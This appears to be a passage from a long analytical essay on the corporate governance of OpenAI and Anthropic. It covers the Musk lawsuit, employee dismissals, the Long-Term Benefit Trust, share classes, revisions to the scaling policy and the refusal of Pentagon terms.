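On paper, this strongly protects the mission. The rule about shareholders goes further than the usual duty to balance interests, but its force depends on what counts as a safety question. Directors choosing between a March and a May release may treat the choice as commercial unless the committee tells them otherwise.

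The committee faces two other difficulties. At first, the two boards had the same members except for Kolter, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The Foundation also has a lot of money at stake. If it still owned 26% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, a delay that reduced the company's value by 10% would cost the Foundation $32.5 billion. Because that money is for charitable work, the directors may find it harder to justify giving it up.

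The attorneys general are the main change since 2023, because neither staff nor Microsoft can pressure them by threatening to leave. They can enforce written conditions, but they probably can't judge whether a model is safe enough, and voters may replace them with people less interested in OpenAI.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's federal case went to trial in Oakland on 27 April 2026. He claimed that his donations, counted at trial as $38 million, had created a charitable trust. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching that trust and enriching themselves, and Microsoft of helping them. Local News Matters reported that he wanted the defendants to give up $134 billion. He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit company.

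According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Musk's lawyers argued that the defendants had reduced the non-profit to a "shell" by moving its staff and intellectual property into the subsidiary. They said OpenAI had abandoned its commitments to openness and safety after the $10 billion Microsoft deal in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that they also cited that year's board crisis in closing, telling jurors that the defendants couldn't win unless the jury believed Altman, whom OpenAI's own board hadn't trusted.

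OpenAI denied that anyone had promised Musk it would stay a non-profit. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that he gave his money without conditions, so he "does not have a charitable trust to enforce". The defence pointed out that Musk had supported creating a for-profit arm, and said he was trying to damage OpenAI because it competes with xAI. It also argued that the restructuring was necessary in an expensive race against Google DeepMind.

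On 18 May a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Gonzalez Rogers was not bound by the verdict but accepted it at once, and Fortune quoted the court as saying the claims "are dismissed as untimely". The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Neither the jurors nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had made a founding promise or broken one.

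The cut-off dates help explain the result. The American Bazaar lists them as 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021 for the three claims. A claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, about the alleged harm before its cut-off date. By the earliest date, OpenAI had created its for-profit arm, taken $1 billion from Microsoft and given Microsoft an exclusive licence to the GPT-3 language model. Musk had also complained on Twitter in September 2020 that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

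Time limits on lawsuits make it hard to enforce a founding commitment that erodes slowly. In 2019 Musk could have sued over a capped-profit subsidiary controlled by the non-profit, but he would have struggled to show much harm. By the time the harm looked serious, he had known about the early steps for years. A company that departs from its promise gradually and in public may therefore be safer in court than one that does so suddenly.

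Musk's position as a private donor was another weakness. In April 2025 OpenAI told the court that California's attorney general had refused to let Musk sue as a "relator", meaning on the state's behalf (*Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025). The attorney general can sue for the public himself but chose to negotiate.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that by 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase on his antitrust claims. These accounts from May record an intention to appeal, not a filing. DW reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, on which appeals courts usually defer to the trial findings. Even a successful appeal would probably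 lead first to more proceedings in the trial court, not to an answer about the promise.

### What happens to employees who object

Employees know more than donors or officials about whether OpenAI keeps its promises, but the company has restricted what they can say after leaving. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise OpenAI, or even reveal that the agreement existed, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements. Even if OpenAI never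 took back any equity, the threat could discourage former employees from telling colleagues and new recruits why they had left.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

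The researchers reject this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

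Both accounts could be partly accurate. A company has good reasons to control who sends confidential information to outsiders, including those it works with, and employees can break such a rule for admirable reasons. The important question is whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone who shared equally sensitive material for an ordinary commercial purpose. The investigators' findings and METR's own record of the exchanges would help answer it. Whatever the company intended, its remaining safety researchers now have reason to be more careful about what they tell an outside evaluator, which makes it harder for outsiders to detect a breach.

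### The delayed share listing

OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it filed confidential paperwork for a stock-market listing in the middle of 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the listing would come in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). In September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing, giving as one reason that there was much to do to meet "what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

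By December the expected date was the first half of 2027, and the reported reasons were financial. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, relays a Financial Times account of weak investor interest after Anthropic's listing. OpenAI had wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but cut its targets to $20 billion and $1.25 trillion. About $11 billion of that was in place at the start of November, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

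Altman may have meant what he said, but the delay is weak evidence that safety came first, because a company that expected a disappointing price would also have delayed. The delay would have been much stronger evidence if investors had been eager to buy.

The losses matter more for the founding commitment than the date does. Kitson reports a quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion. If the company spent cash at that rate, $20 billion would last less than five months. The safety committee can stop a release, but it would have to do so at a company that keeps returning to investors for money.

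### Which explanations fit

The need for capital is the best-supported cause of the early erosion. Musk and the other founders agreed in writing that they needed it, when they had no revenue to protect and no lawsuit in mind. The need followed from their own decision to compete at the frontier. A lab that only studied safety could have relied on donations for much longer, but the founders thought it would have had too little influence, and they may have been right.

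There is also good evidence that people understood the promises differently. By early 2016, Musk and Sutskever had agreed on a meaning of "open" that few outsiders would have guessed. In 2017 the founders seem to have treated the non-profit as one possible route to AGI, while some donors and recruits may have thought it was the point of the project. But a misunderstanding can't explain what happened to the computing pledge, since Leike led the team and knew what he had expected.

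The departures of safety-minded staff fit the idea that a promise weakens when its enforcers leave, but it's harder to say whether the departures or the weakening came first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, and Leike left in 2024, partly because they already disagreed with the company's direction. Their departures then made further changes easier. Comparing how OpenAI treated similar requests from safety staff before and after each departure would show how much difference the people who left had made.

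After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the possible explanations become much harder to separate because the company's value, its number of customers and the strength of its rivals all rose within months of each other. The larger market increased the temptation to break the computing pledge, a well-funded company could more easily replace people who objected, and fear of Google gave managers a reason to discount the distant future. Under all three explanations, the safety team would receive less computing power than promised. OpenAI's internal records of who received computing power each week could help distinguish between them. If the team lost out mainly when demand for ChatGPT surged, the temptation of immediate revenue would be the likelier cause. Competition would be likelier if the team lost out mainly after rivals released new models.

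Even with those records, a reader couldn't tell whether the managers wanted to win for money or for safety. Brockman wrote in his diary about becoming a billionaire, but he also worried there about telling a lie.

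## Anthropic from 2021 to 2026: a trust, a founders' share and a stock-market listing

Anthropic's seven co-founders, who had all worked at OpenAI, made their company a for-profit public benefit corporation from the start, so they never had to convert a charity. Willison (2026) quotes the 2021 charter, which promised to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions use "long term benefit" instead. Neither version specifies what the company should do when acting responsibly would cost it money, so the founders also set up a body that could choose who would decide.

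### The trust as its lawyers designed it

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Five trustees hold "Class T" shares that let them elect some of Anthropic's directors. At first they could elect one of five, then two and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic said at the time that the trustees would elect a majority within four years.

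Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive. Each trustee serves a one-year term, so the other trustees have to reconsider each member every year. The trustees receive advance notice of certain major decisions and can request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse a request to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. Company staff would prepare most of the answers.

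The lawyers provided three ways to change the arrangement. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also do so, but only until the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a supermajority of stockholders could act without the trustees under the override clause, which Morley and colleagues call a failsafe for investors. The lawyers set the required supermajority to grow over time because they expected the need for commitment to increase as the technology became more powerful.

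The charter of that period seems to have made the override harder to use than this suggests. According to the 2024 analysis *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, it needed either separate majorities of several kinds of stock, including 75% of most voting preferred stock, or 85% of all general voting power. Changing the charter's provisions on the trust also needed 75% of the board, or four directors on a board of five, so two directors loyal to the trust could have blocked it. The analysis therefore found the company's description odd, unless the real override was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

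### How the trust gained its majority and lost it again

The trustees were slow to use their power. TIME reported in May 2024 that they would gain the right to fill a second board seat that July and a third that November. If that schedule held, they could have appointed a majority of the board about 17 months before they did.

| Date | What happened | Directors the trust had chosen |
|---|---|---|
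| May 2024 | Jay Kreps, a software executive, joins the board | 1 of 5 |
| November 2024 | The trust is due to gain the right to three of five seats | 1 of 5 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, joins | 2 of 5 |
| February 2026 | The trust gains the right to four of seven seats; Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joins | 3 of 6 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, joins | 4 of 7 |
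| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | 3 of 6 |

The trust's first majority on the board lasted only weeks. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in the post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found that Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties on the board, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Although the trust had the right to a majority, Dario Amodei would normally have decided if its three directors had disagreed with the other three.

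The trustees may have had trouble finding good directors without conflicts of interest. They were also short of people themselves. Two of the original five, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left by the spring of 2024, and by October 2026 only one of the five remained, the global-health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined. But in late October, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed only four trustees, without Cuéllar: Shah; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank; the former central banker Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

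The trustees' lack of a financial stake removes one temptation but doesn't make them experts on dangerous models. Christiano was a well-known AI alignment researcher, and none of the four trustees serving in October had a comparable background. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

The delay is harder to explain away than the choice of people. The trust doesn't have to make public filings of its own, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees proposed directors earlier and met resistance, or proposed nobody.

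### The shares after the listing

Anthropic (2026) reported that its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it sold them at $83 each. The offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised $119.5 billion in total, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. The company now has five kinds of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
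| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

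Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) separates the two sources of control. The Class F share controls three of the seven board seats and the outcome of general shareholder votes, but it does not elect the trust's four directors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, draws the same distinction from the final prospectus, but notes that one of the trust's four seats carries an additional approval requirement. Without that approval, the trust could be left with three of seven directors, one short of a majority.

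New share sales can't dilute the founders' 50.1%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, their share is divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The founders' share disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in the founders' company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date.

The founders own far less of Anthropic than they control. Lichtenberg puts the seven founders' holdings at about 240 million shares each. Anthropic gave 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, to a Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares before the listing. The founders therefore owned about 10% of the economic value. After the listing, Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, each more than the seven founders combined, but neither can vote on general matters.

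Investors agreed to much of this. The Information reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve the founders' special share. Preferred stockholders, who had previously elected one director, also gave up that power. Investors may have trusted the founders, or simply expected a very profitable listing.

### Who can overrule the trust now

Before the listing, the trust's rules were the main gap in the public record. loops found no clause in the September charter that let shareholders override the trustees, and inferred that the power must be in the trust agreement. As late as 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), the company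 filed the trust and founder agreements as exhibits.

After reading the filing closely, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported an earlier plan to give staff a class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some matters, which fits this conclusion. The override's purpose has also changed. In 2023 Anthropic's lawyers presented it as protection for stockholders, but on Mowshowitz's reading the company's leaders and employees are now best placed to use it.

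How easily they could use the override depends on the threshold and on which votes count. If the old figure of 85% still applied and the founders' share counted towards it, the founders would have 50.1% of the vote and need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A holders, or about 70% of that class. Investors without the founders could reach only 49.9%. Under any such rule, the founders could block an override but not carry one out alone. If the founders were deadlocked, their share would follow the Class A vote, and 85% of Class A would be enough.

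The company has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone else. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, directors would then still have to follow the public-benefit provisions. But without the trustees, no outside body would choose most of the people who interpret those provisions.

Some important facts remain private. Anthropic blacked out large parts of its supplier contracts, including the revenue targets attached to some of Google's funding. The trust agreement is public, but it does not show what advice the trustees have given, whether the company followed it, or why the trustees left seats empty for so long.

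### If the trust's directors wanted to delay a profitable model

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that would raise revenue by 10%. The safety test results are ambiguous, the trust's four directors want another six months, and most shareholders want to release it now. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate the delay would cost about $3.4 billion in revenue.

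The trustees couldn't order the delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. But they could tell the directors what they thought and replace those who ignored the mission. If all four seats were filled, those directors could outvote the other three and instruct managers to wait. With one seat vacant, the vote might be tied three to three. If the listed company kept the tie-break from its earlier charter, the chief executive could then release the model.

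Ordinary shareholders would have little legal power to object. They couldn't remove the trust's directors, and the founders could defeat any general resolution. A group with enough stock could sue, though courts defer to directors. Shareholders could also sell. Amazon, which would have no vote on the delay, would lose about $22 billion on paper if the price fell by 10% from a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

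Suppliers have other forms of leverage. After the listing, Google had up to $10 billion of funding left to provide, according to Zinner. The conditions on that funding can include revenue targets, so a long delay could cost Anthropic both revenue and funding. Zinner notes that such contractual rights aren't evidence that any supplier has used them as pressure. Anthropic also has about $70.7 billion of commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The money from the listing makes a six-month delay affordable, but less so if the company had already spent it on the roughly $900 billion of longer-term commitments that Zinner describes, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure.

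The founders' position would probably settle the matter. If they supported the delay, neither investors nor suppliers could easily reverse it. If they opposed it, they couldn't replace the trust's directors by themselves, but they could appeal to employees. Employees hold ordinary equity as well as Class E stock, so a delay would cost many of them money. Employees who left for a competitor would lose their Class E stock, so the people most willing to resign over safety might give up their vote by doing so.

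This would resemble November 2023 at OpenAI, except that Anthropic's staff would have a formal procedure for overruling the trust, so they wouldn't need to threaten to destroy the company. This would favour the directors, because the procedure would at least give them time to explain themselves, which OpenAI's board badly needed to do.

### The promise to pause

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to accelerate progress. That September it published its most important written safety commitment, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which didn't come from the trust. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and required stronger safeguards at each level. It also committed Anthropic to temporarily stop training more powerful models if safeguards fell behind.

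The board could amend the policy after consulting the trust, and it did so several times. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protection. In May 2025, about a week before it released the first model under its third safety level, Anthropic removed theft by sophisticated insiders from that level's security standard. Protecting a model from a company's own engineers is difficult, and the old standard may have been unrealistic. But Anthropic relaxed the requirement just when it was about to become binding, as one would expect if the company's commitments were eroding.

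Anthropic went much further on 24 February 2026, when the third version of the policy dropped the unconditional promise to pause. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved many of the strictest safeguards into the second group. TIME reported that Anthropic would still consider delaying development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, the company promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

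The company's reasons were that tests were worse than expected at showing whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, that governments had done little, and that a single company might be unable to meet some of the highest security standards. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that stopping wouldn't help anyone if competitors kept going.

The last reason is a serious one. Suppose a careful lab has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless one has a 3% chance. If the careful lab pauses and nothing else changes, the combined risk falls from about 4% to 3%. But its customers may switch to the careless lab, and their money may help it move faster. If that raises the careless lab's risk to 5%, the pause has increased the overall risk. By pausing, Anthropic would also lose influence over regulation and lose access to the most capable models, which it uses for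 safety research.

The argument depends on how rivals respond, and a company in a race has strong reason to assume the worst about them. If Anthropic paused, a rival might catch up without taking greater risks, or its own staff might press it to pause too. If every lab reasons as Anthropic does, they all keep going, even if they would all prefer to stop together.

A conditional promise can solve that problem, but only if it is specific. If a company promises to pause when three named rivals do and a named body can check all of them, the rivals can accept the offer and no company has to stop alone. A promise to slow down if the company is ahead and the danger is significant gives rivals nothing to accept, and it lets the company decide whether either condition holds. OpenAI's promise to assist a safety-conscious competitor has the same weakness.

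Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public reporting but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect. Without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that forces anyone to act. Anthropic could reply that the old thresholds were already too vague to force action reliably. Even so, a company with an imprecise limit has to explain why it hasn't crossed it, which puts more pressure on the company than a goal it can revise.

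The revision changed Anthropic's method, but it also eroded the commitment, because it made a lasting cut to what Anthropic had to do. Revising the promise was more honest than quietly ignoring it would have been. The regular risk reports may also make other breaches easier to detect. Difficulty in detecting breaches was one of the main weaknesses of unwritten safety promises. The reports would be most useful if outside reviewers could see the evidence and publish their disagreements without the company's permission.

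Anthropic has since settled on the position that others must move first. As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, Anthropic accepts outside evaluators inside the company but makes the rest of a set of measures called "Pacing the Frontier" depend on the whole industry. In 2023, the company did not want to accelerate AI progress, but Mowshowitz now describes using AI to build better AI as its core business plan. He says Anthropic told investors it would lose to rivals if it failed at this.

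The trust had chosen three of the six directors in office in February 2026. There is no public sign that the trustees opposed the revision. They may have agreed with the argument about rivals, in which case stronger legal powers would have changed nothing.

### Refusing the Pentagon

Three days after Anthropic dropped one promise, it kept another despite serious consequences. It had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in 2025, and its AI model, Claude, was already running on classified networks. The Pentagon then demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. It supported most other military work and argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

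On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with every firm that worked for the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it included similar limits. If those limits are as strong as Anthropic's, the refusal may have helped establish a norm; otherwise, the Pentagon just found a supplier that accepted weaker ones.

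Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law. According to a chronology in *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the California court ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation and closed its case. The ruling protects a company from punishment for its position but doesn't oblige the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic.

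The contract was small for a company that took in about $16 billion in the first half of 2026. The designation was the serious threat, and Anthropic's executives told the court it could cost billions of dollars in revenue. They couldn't have known in February that they would win. This is the best evidence in Anthropic's record that its leaders will keep a commitment when it is expensive.

It is less clear why Anthropic's leaders kept this promise. The refusal was popular with many employees and customers, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's app rankings within days. Giving in would have been just as visible and could have lost the company a lot of trust. It is much easier to tell whether a company has signed a contract that permits mass surveillance than whether it should have paused training. The two decisions that week fit the theory well, because Anthropic kept the clear promise that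 its supporters could enforce and loosened the vague one that would have made it fall behind its competitors. But they also fit a simpler explanation, that its leaders thought the refusal was right and the unilateral pause was not.

### What the founders have pledged to give away

Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. At the offer price, each co-founder's 240 million shares are worth about $19.9 billion, so each would give away nearly $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. The seven pledges total about $112 billion.

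Giving that much away would weaken the temptation to rush. If a delay cut the share price by 10%, a founder who still owned all her shares would lose about $2 billion, while one who had already donated 80% would lose $400 million. But a founder who plans to donate later still has a reason to want a high price. A founder who has already donated might too, if the charities still hold the shares and she cares about what they can buy. She may find it harder to turn down more money for good causes than more money for herself.

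The gifts also don't weaken the founders' control. The Class F vote doesn't depend on how much ordinary stock they own, and Rijo found agreements that let Dario Amodei vote the shares of two charitable shareholders. Founders who give up most of the profit and keep all their votes have less to gain from breaking a promise, but they can break it just as easily. This is still better than if they kept the profit and gave up the votes. However, press accounts describe a pledge rather than a gift, so its value depends partly on what the founders do now that there is a public market for their shares.

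### Insulation, founder control or a weak trust

Supporters of the structure can argue that, unlike OpenAI's, it protects the mission from investors without depriving the company of money. There is strong evidence for this, since Anthropic raised more than $100 billion by selling shares to investors it had warned would generally not affect any vote. Aghion and Bolton's model predicts that investors will demand control when they doubt they will be repaid. These investors were evidently confident enough to invest without control, which also means that they didn't expect the mission to cost them much.

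Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing downplays both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, many shareholders bought in expecting a fairly normal company. They have few votes to punish a costly delay, but they could resent it and sell their shares, making the next round of funding more expensive.

The same facts support the more critical view that Anthropic has replaced investors' power with its founders'. The founders hold the top executive posts and the decisive general vote, and together with employees they can apparently overrule the trust. The listing strengthened the founders but left the trust's right to four board seats in place. Daniela Amodei, the president and a co-founder, also sits on the board committee that receives notice of new trustees. This concentration of power protects safety as long as the founders care more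 about it than shareholders do. The Pentagon dispute suggests that they will accept losses for some principles. The revised scaling policy shows that they will also give up a safety promise if they come to believe that winning the race is safer.

A third view is that the trust is too weak to matter. It took a long time to appoint a board majority, lost that majority within weeks, and has no public record of stopping anything. This is a fair description of the period up to late 2026, but the trust would also have no such record if the founders avoided proposals they knew the trustees would reject. How the trustees fill the empty board seat would be an informative test. Appointing someone known for challenging the founders on safety would be stronger evidence of independence than any clause, while appointing someone everyone found acceptable would leave the question open.

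The trust would matter most after the founders leave. Once fewer than three remain, the Class F share ends, and the trustees would have more influence over the board than anyone else. The board would also split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. But Class A holders would then have the whole general vote, and if a supermajority of shareholders could still override the trust, the founders could no longer block it.
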